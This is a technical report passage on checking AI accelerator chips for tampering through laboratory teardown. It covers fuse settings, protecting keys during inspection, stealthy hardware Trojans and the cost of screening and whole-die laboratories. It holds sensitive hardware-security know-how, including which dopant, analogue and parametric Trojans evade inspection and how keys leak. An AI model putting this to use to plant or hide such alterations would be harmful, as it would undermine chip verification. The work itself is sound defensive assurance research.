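| An unknown signing key is approved | Fuses or antifuses | Another party can produce firmware that the chip accepts | A cloud company installed its own key |
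| The fuse counter does not fit the declared history | Fuses or antifuses | The chip missed an update or ran undeclared firmware | The vendor's record of updates is wrong |

A fuse counter stops an owner from going back to old firmware with known flaws. After certain security updates, the chip permanently sets one more fuse in the counter and then rejects firmware with a lower version number. Suppose the declared updates should have set six fuses. If the laboratory finds four, the chip still accepts versions it should have rejected. If it finds eight, the chip has probably run newer firmware than its owner declared, or somebody has set the fuses directly.

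Because fuses change in only one direction, an unset secure boot fuse means that nobody has ever permanently enabled secure boot on that chip, unless somebody has physically repaired the fuse. If the fuse is set, secure boot is on now, but the owner could have enabled it just before handing over the chip. The verifier should therefore leave as little time as possible between choosing a chip and taking custody of it.

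Most of these settings are specific to individual chips, so the verifier needs to sample hundreds of chips, as for other single-chip alterations. Reading the antifuses of 230 chips under a microscope would take one team about a year, at a day of preparation and a few hours of scanning per chip. The laboratory could instead read all 230 chips electrically and check a few, chosen at random, under the microscope. This would catch chips whose electrical readout shows a wrong setting, but if only a small share of the chips gave false readouts, it would probably miss them.

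### Keeping the keys secret

A laboratory that can check a fuse may also be able to read a secret key stored beside it. In *Silicon Security Services* (2023), IOActive offers to extract firmware and cryptographic keys from ROM, fuses and flash, but only for customers with a legitimate purpose. Two states that distrust each other would need stronger protection than a laboratory's promise to restrict its work in this way.

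Some stored values are harmless to reveal. The RP2350's fuses, for example, hold a hash of the key that checks firmware signatures, and nobody can use the hash to sign anything. But a key that decrypts firmware must stay secret, as must the device key. Hepp and colleagues conclude that if a device keeps its encryption and secure boot keys in unprotected memory, someone who read them would gain total control of it.

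If each chip has its own key, a laboratory that learns the key can impersonate only the chip it has destroyed. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend unique keys, or cryptography that avoids storing valuable long-term secrets in the chip. A single teardown can expose a decryption key shared by a whole product line, so the parties should find out whether the chips contain shared keys before they agree to any teardown.

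The verifier can also revoke a chip's key before the laboratory opens the package, so that nobody accepts the key's signatures afterwards. Baker and colleagues note that cryptographic systems commonly support revocation. Revocation protects only future statements. Someone with the key could still forge a backdated statement, or perhaps decrypt messages recorded while the chip was in use. If both parties kept dated copies of all genuine statements, those copies would expose the forgery. To protect old messages, the designer has to use temporary encryption keys that nobody can later work out from the device key.

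The parties could also agree that the laboratory will read only certain cells and leave metal over the rest. This requires care because neighbouring bits in a file may be far apart on the chip. The RP2350 divides its antifuses into 24 blocks, each holding one bit of every stored word. A key that fills several words is therefore spread across all 24 blocks, and the laboratory would have to leave the same rows covered in each block to keep the key hidden.

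Another temporary solution uses the fact that neighbouring cells share a contact. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every pair contains a 1 and looks the same in the image. A designer could protect keys this way but leave the cells beside the settings blank, so that the laboratory could still read the settings. The team expects that better techniques will eventually make it possible to read the paired cells separately.

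Somebody could also destroy an antifuse key before the teardown by setting all its bits to 1. But anyone who can do that might also be able to change the security settings, so both parties should record the settings first and supervise the erasure.

Hepp and colleagues list memory encryption and antifuses among the defences against reading keys. The RP2350 results weaken the case for relying on antifuses alone. Encryption may be stronger, but Skorobogatov and Vertal argue that an attacker could still recover the data by exploiting flaws in the memory's controller or probing the chip's wires. They did not demonstrate this on the airbag chip, whose data were unencrypted.

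If a designer encrypts the settings as well as the keys, the laboratory cannot check the settings by looking at the cells. It would be better to encrypt only the keys. The verifier loses little by not reading the keys, because even a perfect reading would not show whether somebody else had a copy.

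## Alterations a laboratory may miss

No laboratory can guarantee that it will identify tampering. It can fail because its method cannot detect the change, because the change lies outside the area it examined, or because the tampering left no physical trace. A different instrument may reveal a change that the first one missed, and imaging more of the die may reveal one in an unexpected place. Neither helps if somebody copied a key without altering the chip.

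Dorschel and colleagues studied only swaps between cells from the same library, because they consider no practical defence feasible against an attacker who can make arbitrary changes in the factory. They add that more powerful changes often require noticeable departures from normal factory practice or the help of more people. A change that is hard to see in the laboratory may therefore be risky for the attacker to make.

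Besides look-alike cells and backdoors in the agreed design, four kinds of tampering are especially hard for a laboratory to detect: changed doping, small analogue additions, changed process conditions and copied keys.

### Changed doping

Factories add two kinds of impurities, called dopants, to silicon. One kind produces n-type silicon, which has extra electrons, and the other produces p-type silicon, which has too few. A transistor needs regions of both types in a particular arrangement. If the factory uses the wrong dopant in one region, the transistor may be stuck on or off, although its outline and wiring look unchanged.

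Becker and colleagues argued in 2013 that a foundry could weaken a chip's security by altering its doping, and that optical inspection would not reveal the change. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether doping is invisible in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). It had seemed plausible that it was, because dopant atoms are sparse, about one for every 242 silicon atoms by the team's figure.

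The team used a chip that the Japanese company Rohm had made in a 180-nanometre process, with cells whose function depends only on doping. Designers use such cells to stop competitors from copying a circuit, but they pose the same problem for an analyst as a doping Trojan. The chip had ten copies of each of ten cell configurations. After the researchers polished it down to the contact layer, the configurations looked almost the same under an optical microscope. In an SEM, the contacts differed clearly in brightness, and a focused ion beam used as a microscope showed enough of the difference to identify the cells.

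A laboratory needs to image a chip with an electron or ion beam to detect doping changes. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019), a paper on protecting chips from untrusted foundries, describes these changes as detectable with optical microscopy, but Sugawara's optical images do not support that.

The differences in brightness come from an effect called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable beam voltage, more electrons leave the surface than the beam delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. Electrons from the silicon under a contact flow in to replace the missing ones. If the contact connects to a large conducting region, many electrons arrive, so the voltage stays low and the contact looks bright. If a junction between n-type and p-type silicon blocks their path, few arrive and the voltage rises. The positive charge then pulls emitted electrons back before they reach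 the detector, and the contact looks dark.

Each contact region can be n-type or p-type, and so can the well, the larger region around it, which gives four combinations. Sugawara and colleagues reported that one combination looked white and the other three black at a magnification of 1,500, but all four had different shades at 6,000 and above. They calculated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at 1,500, so it would need up to 16 times as many, about 1,230, at 6,000.

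### Whether the method scales to a whole die

Sugawara and colleagues expected this estimate to hold for newer processes, but they measured only the 180-nanometre chip. If each image covered as many gates as it did on that chip, and a gate had four transistors on average, a 2 mm² security block on an H100 would need about 250,000 images at the lower magnification and 4 million at the higher one. The analysts also knew where the unusual cells were and what they could contain, so the experiment did not measure how often a search without this knowledge would succeed.

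Other researchers have imaged larger areas or smaller features, but with less detail about the doping. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* includes an image with doping contrast across about 800 by 800 micrometres of an Opteron, an AMD server processor. That is 0.64 mm², less than a thousandth of the area of an H100 die.

DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) worked on a much more modern process in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*. They thinned the silicon from the back to less than 5 micrometres and used voltage contrast to locate the n-type wells. The wells' locations show which type of transistor belongs where and help analysts identify the power wires deeper in the chip. The team then removed the remaining silicon with xenon difluoride gas, which also etched away the transistors. The method can therefore reveal a misplaced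 well, but the article does not show that it can reveal a wrongly doped transistor in a correct well.

Sugawara's result refutes the claim that doping changes are undetectable, but none of this work involved searching a whole modern die for them. Dubrova and colleagues judged in 2015 that detection was possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large designs, and the newer experiments do not refute that. In 2026 Hepp and colleagues still wrote that scanning electron microscopy cannot detect these changes, then listed passive voltage contrast as a way to detect them. The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to ordinary images.

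Newer transistors might make some doping changes easier to see. In many FinFET processes, the factory grows the contact regions of p-type transistors from a mixture of silicon and germanium. Exchanging p-type and n-type regions would then change the material as well as the dopants, which chemical analysis could show. Neither Sugawara's team nor DiBattista's tested this.

Electrical tests are the main alternative to imaging. In an earlier paper on scoring chip layouts, Trippel and colleagues expected tests after manufacture to catch doping changes, because such changes give the attacker little control over when the Trojan acts. Becker's example is evidence against relying on those tests. According to Dubrova and colleagues, it reduced the security of a random number generator from 128 bits to 32, but the generator still passed its built-in self-test and standard tests of randomness.

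An ordinary self-test applies the same patterns every time, so an attacker who knows them can design an alteration that passes. Dubrova and colleagues propose making the patterns depend on a key programmed into the chip after manufacture, or having a remote server choose new patterns for each test. If the patterns exercise the altered circuit, that circuit would produce the expected 32-bit result by accident only about once in 4.3 billion tests. However, designers have to build this kind of test into the chip, and a foundry able to alter the generator could also alter the test circuit.

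### Small analogue additions

Digital circuits treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, whereas analogue circuits respond to the values in between, such as a charge that builds up gradually. Researchers showed with a design called A2 that a tiny analogue addition could give an attacker control of a processor. The analogue version needs two extra cells, compared with 91 for a digital version. Trippel and colleagues consider A2 the stealthiest known Trojan that adds circuitry.

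Measurements of power or electromagnetic emissions are very unlikely to detect an alteration of only two cells. According to Dubrova and colleagues, the smallest Trojan such methods can detect is 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On an H100, that would be 8 to 80 million transistors.

Trippel and colleagues argued in *T-TER* that comprehensively inspecting every die for the most advanced Trojans is infeasible. Puschner and colleagues later found all 16 added cells in a blind test by comparing the chip with its layout file, which partly counters that argument. An added analogue part also takes up space, so the same comparison might find it.

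However, the cells in that test were ordinary logic. Chips also contain many small capacitors, which fill empty space and steady the supply voltage, so a capacitor in one of these spaces is not suspicious in itself. The laboratory may have to trace the capacitor's wiring to discover that it connects to something it shouldn't.

Following every wire on the die would take too long, so a laboratory may want to strip and image only limited areas. Trippel and colleagues observe that every documented Trojan an attacker can control has a wire that connects to a security-critical wire or runs directly beside one. A laboratory could therefore list the security-critical wires, follow each one through the images and look for an unexpected branch or neighbour.

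The software from their earlier paper could help draw up the list. It reads a layout file and finds the exposed stretches of critical wires and the empty spaces where extra parts would fit. The team ran it on more than 60 layouts of three designs, most of which had some protection against Trojans. Even effective defences could leave tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan, so a laboratory might have many places to check.

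The search also depends on choosing the right wires. In *T-TER*, a designer marks the most important ones and the software adds those that influence them, up to two gates back, so tampering three gates back would be outside the list. The study's encryption circuit alone had more than 1,000 wires to protect, some of which ran much farther than any others in the layout. The extra parts may also be far from the wire they affect. A laboratory that images only the wire's surroundings could then see a suspicious connection but not what is at the other end, though the connection would be enough to justify imaging more.

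Neither paper tests the idea on a stripped chip, so the case for examining limited areas relies on a sound argument about wiring and on Puschner's results for digital cells, without a demonstration on an analogue Trojan.

Trippel and colleagues propose surrounding critical wires with guard wires, so that nobody can attach anything to a critical wire without moving or cutting a guard. To check for tampering, a tester sends a pulse down the guard wire and times the reflections, which reveal its length and bends. In 45-nanometre layouts, the guards covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires and increased power, delay and area by roughly 1%. The team calculated that 24 repeated measurements would reveal the smallest possible detour in a guard wire with 99% confidence, but it simulated these measurements rather than making them on a manufactured chip.

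### Laser imaging of a working chip

A laboratory could also look for doping changes and added capacitors while the chip still works. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (*Trojan Awakener*, 2021) used laser logic state imaging, a technique from failure analysis. They stopped the chip's clock, made the supply voltage rise and fall slightly about 80,000 times a second, and scanned the back of the silicon with infrared light. The changing voltage makes the light reflected from each transistor vary by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off. They then subtracted an image of an unaltered chip. No transistor has to switch during the scan, so a Trojan can show up before it is triggered.

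The team tested this imaging method on three FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. Two were made with 28-nanometre processes and one with a 20-nanometre process. The images showed small changes to single logic elements and a rerouted signal. On one of the 28-nanometre chips, the team also detected two standard test Trojans, one of which added only six gates.

Krachenfels and colleagues think the method should also show altered doping and added capacitors in ordinary chips, because earlier experiments found that both affect the reflected light. They could not test this because such changes would have to be made during fabrication. They also warn that a change confined to the metal wiring might not show.

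The light spot is about a micrometre wide, so on an H100 it would cover about 77 transistors. One wrongly doped transistor would alter only a small part of the signal. Speed is a smaller problem. The team spent at least 2.1 milliseconds on each point. At that rate, with points half a micrometre apart, scanning a 2 mm² block would take just under five hours and scanning a whole H100 die would take 79 days. The researchers also had to remove the larger capacitors from each circuit board because these smoothed out the voltage changes. An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts would probably be harder to prepare.

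### Changed process conditions

A foundry can also follow the layout exactly but make part of the chip badly. Dubrova and colleagues call this a parametric Trojan and give thinner wires, weakened transistors and exposure to radiation as examples. The affected part produces errors or fails when the chip uses it heavily. If that part counts or logs the chip's activity, the chip could pass every inspection when new and stop keeping proper records a year later. Dubrova and colleagues define this type of Trojan but do not test a way to detect it.

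The laboratory can look for such changes in the cross-section it cuts before stripping. For finer detail, it can use a transmission electron microscope, which can resolve the lattice of silicon atoms in a transistor's channel, according to *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy* (Vickers, Freeman and Leslie, 2023). Each slice shows only a few transistors out of billions, so it is hard to know where to cut. It is also hard to know how much variation is normal.

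Suppose the wires in one layer are normally 20 nanometres wide, with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre. If the foundry made all of them 2 nanometres narrower, the average width of 25 wires would be ten standard errors below normal. The laboratory would almost certainly notice this if it also measured a reference chip on the same microscope to rule out a calibration error. If the foundry narrowed only one wire by 2 nanometres, the evidence would be weak, because about one in 44 unaltered wires is at least that narrow by chance. The difference would also be less than half the width of a 5-nanometre pixel.

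Radiation damage is harder to detect in images because much of it consists of trapped charge and atomic-scale defects. Electrical measurements of leakage and switching voltage are more likely to show it, but ordinary ageing changes the same properties.

A laboratory can test for the weakness itself with a stress test, which runs chips at high temperature and voltage so that they wear out faster. Suppose 1% of normal chips and 20% of weakened ones fail during the test. A laboratory testing 11 chips would then have a 91% chance of seeing at least one failure if the chips were weakened, and a 10% chance if they were normal. One failure is therefore enough reason to strip the failed chip and find the cause, but not enough to accuse anybody. Data centres' repair records could also help if they showed repeated failures in the same security circuit.

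### Keys copied without opening the chip

Someone can copy a device key without changing anything in the chip. An employee may record the key when the factory installs it, or an attacker may read it through a software flaw. Keys can also leak through a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Krachenfels and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used such measurements to extract the keys that protect recent FPGAs, and another in which researchers used laser imaging to recover a key from a microcontroller's working memory.

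Some of these methods leave traces around the chip. Laser imaging requires access to the bare silicon and usually some changes to the board, which a laboratory might notice when examining the solder and heat sink. A copy made at the factory or through software doesn't leave these traces.

Some evidence suggests that specialists consider keys an easier target than doping. Hepp and colleagues interviewed experts to develop a severity score from 0 to 10 for attacks that involve reverse engineering. Reading keys from unprotected memory scored 7.36 and a doping Trojan 4.16, mainly because the key attack is easier to carry out. Their example of the key attack uses a microscope and destroys the chip, so it provides little evidence of how often people copy keys without a trace.

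The verifier's best chance of detecting a copied key is to catch it in use. A chip unplugged and in the verifier's custody can't sign anything. If the verifier sends out a new random number and receives it back with that chip's valid signature, somebody else must have the key. This works best against a thief who doesn't know that the chip has left the data centre, but the inspected party knows which chips it handed over and can stop using their keys. Two simultaneous replies from distant places would also expose a copy, but an attacker can avoid that by preventing the original chip from replying.

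Checks that do not depend on the chip's key can limit the damage. Baker and colleagues propose separate devices that record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. A statement forged with a copied key would not change those recordings.

### False alarms

Many innocent events produce the same evidence as tampering. For example, failure analysts use voltage contrast to find broken connections. A missing via can interrupt the flow of electrons to a contact and darken it, much as wrong doping would.

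Some unexpected circuits are legitimate. Dubrova and colleagues point out that manufacturers often have permission to add redundant circuitry so that more chips work despite defects. Designers also issue corrected masks during a product's life, and may use doping-dependent cells to prevent copying. Without the designer's records, a laboratory could easily mistake any of these changes for a Trojan.

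The laboratory can itself create false evidence. Puschner explains in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* that a hair can hide a whole row of cells on a 28-nanometre chip. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) reports that if analysts carry a freshly milled sample through the air to the microscope, gas molecules stick to its surface and contaminate it. It proposes combining the ion mill and the microscope in one instrument.

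Examining a second chip made from the same masks removes most accidental findings, because dust or a random defect rarely occurs at the same place twice. If the errors on different chips were independent, only about one of the 4,800 false flags expected in a security block of 20 million cells would recur on the second chip, and examining a third would almost certainly eliminate it.

In practice, errors on different chips are not completely independent. Software that confuses two types of cell will make the same mistake on every chip, so the laboratory should photograph any repeated finding with a different instrument or from the other side of the chip. If the same structure appears again, it probably came from the layout file, the masks or a consistent fault in the manufacturing process. A flaw in a mask, for example, prints the same defect on one die after another.

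Finding the same alteration in several chips distinguishes a systematic change from a random defect, but it doesn't show whether the change was deliberate. To judge that, analysts have to work out what the change does. An extra connection that bypasses a signature check is much more suspicious than a misshapen wire that only makes the chip slower. Analysts should also ask the designer for the chip's revision history and check whether the change appears only in chips from certain dates or factories.

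An alteration made to only one chip will not appear on a second, so the laboratory cannot dismiss a finding because it fails to repeat. It has to examine the spot for signs of alteration, such as straight cut edges or traces of gallium, and should do so before stripping that area further. Comparing the images with those taken before each preparation step can show whether the damage was already there.

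### Who made the change

Even conclusive evidence of a deliberate change does not identify the person responsible. If every chip from a mask set has the same altered cell, somebody changed the layout file or the masks before the factory printed the wafers. According to Dorschel and colleagues, this could be somebody who intercepts the file in transit, a hacker who breaks into the foundry's storage or upload site, or a single employee with access to the files. Honest colleagues could then process the altered file without noticing the change. The designer could also have sent the foundry a different file from the one it gave the verifier.

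Records can narrow the possible explanations for a change. If the foundry's stored copy of the layout matches the chip and the designer's copy does not, the change probably happened during or after the transfer to the foundry, or the designer kept two versions. Examining the chip alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but file signatures and dated copies held by a third party would help.

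If a single chip has been altered, the suspects include everyone who has handled it, from the packaging plant to the laboratory's staff. A rival could also plant an obvious alteration to discredit the chip's owner or maker. Dubrova and colleagues mention claims of hidden circuits in some personal computers and of weakened random number generators in some processors, and note that nobody had confirmed them. An accusation based only on a strange structure could similarly remain unresolved.

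A chip with a working backdoor is unsafe to rely on, no matter who put the backdoor there, so the verifier may be able to reject the affected chips while the parties investigate who was responsible.

### The best available tests

The last column gives the smallest process on which researchers have tested the method against that class of alteration or a close substitute.

| Class of alteration | Best available test | Strength of evidence | Smallest process tested |
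|---|---|---|---|
| Changed doping | Voltage-contrast images of the contact layer | Direct but limited: one test chip with known cells, and no blind search of a whole die | 180 nm for all four combinations; 10 nm for wells only |
| Small analogue addition | Electron microscope images of the cells and of the wiring around critical wires, compared with the layout file | Indirect: a blind test found all 16 added logic cells, but none was analogue | 28 nm, for digital cells only |
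| Changed process conditions | Cross-sections and electrical measurements compared with reference chips, followed by stress tests | Weak: the instruments are well established, but the cited work includes no test on deliberately weakened chips | None |
| Key copied without opening the chip | Watching for new signatures while the chip is unplugged and in custody | Reasoning only; examining the chip cannot reveal the copy | Not applicable |

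## Equipment, staff, time and cost

A laboratory's cost depends mainly on how much of each die it images. The estimates here compare two kinds. A screening laboratory examines the packages and stored settings of a few hundred chips a year and images the security block of some of them. A whole-die laboratory images every layer of a few complete processors.

### Instruments and prices

Karadağ and colleagues put the price of sample-preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars. The most versatile instrument combines a focused ion beam with an SEM. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ordered one in September 2025 for up to $1.8 million, according to the procurement database HigherGov (2025). NIST's six-year contract from March 2026 is worth up to about $4.5 million and may include years of servicing (HigherGov 2026). The British government's Contracts Finder (2025) lists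 one for £1.43 million, or about $1.9 million at $1.33 to the pound. The NIH and British instruments are for biology, so a version equipped for chips could cost more.

The NIH bought a Helios 5 Hydra, and several universities own the same model. Binghamton University's *Plasma FIB-SEM* is from the same family, and its ion beam can cover a field at most 0.9 mm wide. A 2 mm² security block would need about four fields of that size, and an H100 die about 1,000. The instrument therefore suits a screening laboratory, while a whole-die laboratory would polish or etch the entire surface at once.

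According to the University of Alabama's *Hydra CV PFIB-FE SEM*, the machine can also identify chemical elements and can cut with argon, nitrogen, oxygen or xenon. These ions leave no gallium on the chip, so any gallium the laboratory finds must have come from earlier work. The absence of gallium doesn't rule out tampering, though, because an attacker could have used the same kind of machine.

A transmission electron microscope can show whether a foundry has thinned an insulating layer or changed a material. HKUST(GZ)'s *高分辨率透射电子显微镜* describes one at a university in Guangzhou that resolves 0.12 nanometres and also does chemical analysis. Instead of buying a microscope, a verifier could pay a commercial laboratory to do the work. One laboratory quoted the antifuse researchers just over $3,000 per slice. At an assumed price of $3 million, a microscope would cost about as much as 1,000 slices,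 not counting the pay of the staff who run it.

In the table, "assumed" marks prices chosen for the estimate that have no published source.

| Stage | Equipment and purpose | Price used | Screening laboratory | Whole-die laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package imaging | Optical, acoustic and X-ray instruments, to find repairs and hidden parts | $1.5 million a set (assumed) | 1 | 1 |
| Opening and stripping | Mills, polishers, acid cabinets and etchers, to expose each layer | $1 million, or $3 million for whole dies (assumed) | 1 | 1 |
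| Ion and electron microscopy | Combined instruments, to strip small areas, read antifuses and identify elements | $3 million each, within the $1.8–4.5 million range in HigherGov's records | 3 | 2 |
| Electron microscopy | SEMs, to photograph large areas | $1.8 million each, the NIH's price for a combined instrument | 0 | 6 |
| Transmission electron microscopy | Atomic-scale images of thin slices | $3,000 a slice | 50 slices a year | 50 slices a year |
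| Electrical probing | Test boards and fine needles, to read settings and measure suspect transistors | $1 million (assumed) | 1 | 1 |
| Storage and computing | To keep, join and compare images | $0.5 million, or $3 million for whole dies (assumed) | 1 | 1 |

The instruments would cost $13 million for the screening laboratory and $25.3 million for the whole-die laboratory. Maintenance costs less. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *Service Contract for Helios NanoLab600i* (2025) covers an ion-beam microscope and an SEM for nearly a year at £77,028, or about $51,000 per instrument. The estimates assume $100,000 each because newer machines may cost more to service.

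### Data from one die

Imaging one layer of an 814 mm² die at 5 nanometres and one byte per pixel produces about 33 terabytes. Imaging the whole die produces about 720 terabytes if the laboratory uses 5-nanometre pixels for the lowest six wiring layers, 50-nanometre pixels for the nine above them and 1.25-nanometre pixels for the contact layer. Overlaps between image tiles raise this to about 890 terabytes. Imaging only a security block, with 5-nanometre pixels for all wiring layers and 1.25-nanometre pixels for the contact layer, produces about 3 terabytes.

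The contact layer accounts for nearly three-quarters of the whole-die total. To reduce such loads, Al Hasan and colleagues suggest first scanning a large area coarsely to locate the structures of interest, then rescanning those places at higher resolution. A verifier with the layout file would know where the look-alike cells and critical circuits are, and could reserve the highest resolution for them.

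The laboratory should keep the original images as well as the results, because the inspected party may dispute a finding years later. At three dies a year, the images and a backup copy would need about 5.3 petabytes (5,300 terabytes) of additional storage annually.

### Staff

| Role | Main work | Screening laboratory | Whole-die laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation | Opening packages and stripping layers | 4 | 6 |
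| Microscopy | Running the instruments and checking image quality | 3 | 6 |
| Failure analysis | Examining packages, reading settings, explaining defects | 3 | 2 |
| Image analysis | Joining images, running the comparison, reviewing flags | 2 | 15 |
| Circuit extraction | Working out what an unexpected structure does | 1 | 2 |
| Chip design and security | Choosing critical circuits and judging findings | 2 | 3 |
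| Management and records | Safety, custody, computing and reports | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 17 | 37 |

These numbers are judgements, apart from the image analysts at the whole-die laboratory, whose number follows from the false flags calculated below.

Stripping the layers off a modern chip is probably the skill that takes longest to learn. Each practice attempt destroys a chip, and the right recipe depends on the layers' materials and thickness. The literature mostly covers older chips, so newcomers can't learn much from it. Failure analysis also takes years of practice. One of Nvidia's principal failure analysis engineers was already testing its processors in December 2000.

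Programmers who analyse images should be easier to recruit. Al Hasan and colleagues note that finding features in chip images has much in common with analysing medical scans, although chip images are more repetitive. Circuit extraction and design review need engineers who know how chips are built, and chip design companies employ many of them.

People who already combine these skills mostly work for chipmakers, defence organisations and a few universities. ASM International's *Hardware Security and Counterfeiting* (2025), the programme of a failure-analysis conference session, lists chairs from Boeing and Raytheon and speakers from the University of Florida. At a related conference, staff of the research organisation Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory won the best poster prize for work on recovering the designs of old chips (DiBattista, *7th IEEE International Conference on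 Physical Assurance and Inspection of Electronics (PAINE)*, 2025). Karadağ and colleagues write that the field has no broad hobbyist community or widespread commercial use that would train more people.

New instruments may arrive long before a new team is ready to use them. The NIH's contract for its microscope, for example, ran for only four months.

### How much work software saves

A 2026 method from Dorschel and colleagues removed nearly three-quarters of the false flags for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. If the number of false flags for added cells stayed the same, a security block on an H100 would produce about 1,440 false flags instead of 4,800. An analyst spending one minute on each would need 24 hours to review them instead of 80. A whole die would produce about 590,000, or nearly five years of work for one person.

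The method achieved this gain without machine learning, but on 65-nanometre chips it produced far more false alarms than the older method. A laboratory should therefore test its software on chips made with the process it will inspect before deciding how many analysts to hire.

Machine learning is most useful for tracing wires and vias in the images, but the model first needs labelled examples. According to *SAMSEM* (2026), analysts often label some images from every layer of every chip by hand, then train a model to process the rest. Labelling 50 images for each of 15 layers, at an hour per image, would take 750 hours. *SAMSEM* aims to remove this step for metal wires with a model that works on new chips without retraining.

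Training data are scarce because companies rarely publish images of their chips. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) addresses this with artificial images. Researchers can also generate such images from layout files, which give the correct label for every structure. A verifier with the layout file could even use it to label real images of the sampled chips, which would save much of the 750 hours. If a chip had been altered, a few of these labels would be wrong, but they would have little effect on a model trained on millions of correct ones.

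Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will still have to correct the output of automatic recognition. Chips differ in shapes and materials, and each microscope produces different contrast and noise, so a model that works well on one set of images may fail on another. Many studies report the share of pixels labelled correctly, which can be misleading because a few wrong pixels between two wires may show a connection that doesn't exist. The reviewers recommend software that estimates the uncertainty of its results and flags doubtful places for an analyst.

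Nvidia's failure-analysis team used the company's own graphics processors to cut the processing time for a three-dimensional X-ray from 12 hours to five minutes. An analyst still has to interpret the result.

### Estimate for a screening laboratory

Most published estimates of teardown time are for recovering an unknown design. *Design for Assurance* (2023) warns that reverse engineering a chip with billions of transistors may take years, while Al Hasan and colleagues speak of months. A verifier that has the layout file has less work to do, especially if it images only part of the chip.

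Suppose the screening laboratory receives 230 chips a year, the random sample needed to find an altered chip when 1% of a fleet is altered. It photographs, X-rays and electrically tests each one and reads its settings through the test connections. This takes about two working days per chip. One X-ray instrument is enough, since each scan takes four hours.

Some of the 230 chips then go on to be opened, including any that look suspicious and others chosen at random. The estimate assumes:

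- two days to open the package and two days to read the antifuses, somewhat longer than the researchers needed for the RP2350;
- half a day to remove each of 16 layers from the security block;
- 35 hours to scan those layers, at the speed assumed in the earlier scanning calculation;
- three weeks per chip in total, including repeats;
- three microscopes with their operators, each working 48 weeks a year.

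The laboratory could then examine the security blocks of 48 chips a year. At the scanning speed of the blind test by Puschner and colleagues, each chip would take about ten weeks and the laboratory could examine only 14 a year.

Fourteen blocks are plenty for finding a change shared by a whole mask set, but far too few for finding alterations to single chips by random search. If 1% of chips were altered inside the security block, a random sample of 48 blocks would have a 38% chance of including an altered one, and a sample of 14 would have a 13% chance.

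### Estimate for a whole-die laboratory

With the mixture of pixel sizes described above, scanning one die takes about 415 days of continuous imaging on a single SEM, 300 of them for the contact layer. If the microscope spends 70% of the year collecting useful images, with the rest lost to overlaps, failed images and servicing, scanning takes about 85 weeks. Stripping adds 16 weeks, assuming one week per layer, so one die takes about 100 weeks in total. Six microscopes working on six dies would finish about three a year.

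If the six dies came from the same masks, the laboratory could divide the scanning among them and assemble the first complete set of images in about seven months. This approach would work only for finding alterations that all six dies share.

Imaging only a fifth of the contact layer at the highest magnification would reduce scanning to 175 days per die and double the output to about six dies a year. A microscope with 91 beams could cut the original 415 days to about five, if each beam worked at the assumed speed. Stripping would then take most of the time, and dies stripped to the required flatness would be harder to supply than scanning capacity.

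The estimate depends heavily on scanning speed. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved, the six microscopes together would need about four years to image one die. A timed trial on a chip from the relevant manufacturing process should therefore come before any order of equipment for a whole-die laboratory.

A lab would need fifteen image analysts to review about 590,000 false flags on each of three dies a year. If the dies came from the same masks, the analysts could start with flags that appear on more than one die, and a much smaller team might be enough.

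| Yearly cost | Screening laboratory | Whole-die laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments, spread over five years | $2.6 million | $5.1 million |
| Maintenance of large instruments | $0.4 million | $0.9 million |
| Staff, at an assumed $250,000 each | $4.25 million | $9.25 million |
| Rooms, chemicals and power (assumed) | $1 million | $2 million |
| Transmission electron microscope slices | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
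| Replacing destroyed chips, at $68,750 each | $3.3 million for 48 | $0.6 million for 9 |
| Total | $11.7 million | $18 million |

Of the nine chips at the whole-die laboratory, three are for imaging, three are for cross-sections and three are spares. At the screening laboratory, 182 chips survive the examination. If their owner refused to take them back, replacing them would add $12.5 million and bring the total to $24.2 million.

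Running both laboratories would cost about $30 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $6.9 billion price of 100,000 accelerators. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a government or a large AI company. Finding experienced staff and reliably stripping very large dies will be harder than funding the work.

### Laboratories that exist now

Several laboratories have worked on leading-edge chips, though for other purposes.

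| Place | Laboratory or team | Most relevant work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | TechInsights | Identified the makers of dies and memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C | Finding the maker doesn't require checking every cell |
| United States and Taiwan | Nvidia | Finds failed transistors in its own processors | Its analysts usually start from a known fault |
| United States | DiBattista and colleagues | Stripped a full 10-nanometre chip from the back | No comparison with a layout file |
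| Switzerland | Paul Scherrer Institute | X-rayed a piece of a 7-nanometre chip | The piece was less than 5 micrometres across |
| Germany and Belgium | Puschner, Dorschel and their colleagues | Searched four chips for changed cells | Nothing newer than 28 nanometres |
| Japan | Sugawara and colleagues | Distinguished doping in specially designed cells | A 180-nanometre test chip |

None of this work compares a complete leading-edge processor with its layout file. A verifier would have to combine TechInsights' or Nvidia's experience with modern chips with the search methods that academic teams have tested on older ones.

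Nvidia's laboratory has much of the equipment a verifier would want, including scanning electron microscopes, X-ray instruments, laser imaging and needles fine enough to probe single transistors. A small team handles dozens of requests a week, and one manager says the team fully explained a failed board within a few days. The team's sites in Santa Clara and Hsinchu would suit an American verifier that trusts Nvidia, but not a Chinese buyer that distrusts it.

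The commercial firm IOActive offers services close to what a verifier needs. It compares current chips with a known good one at the transistor level, and examines samples of a client's supply for counterfeits to a chosen level of statistical confidence.

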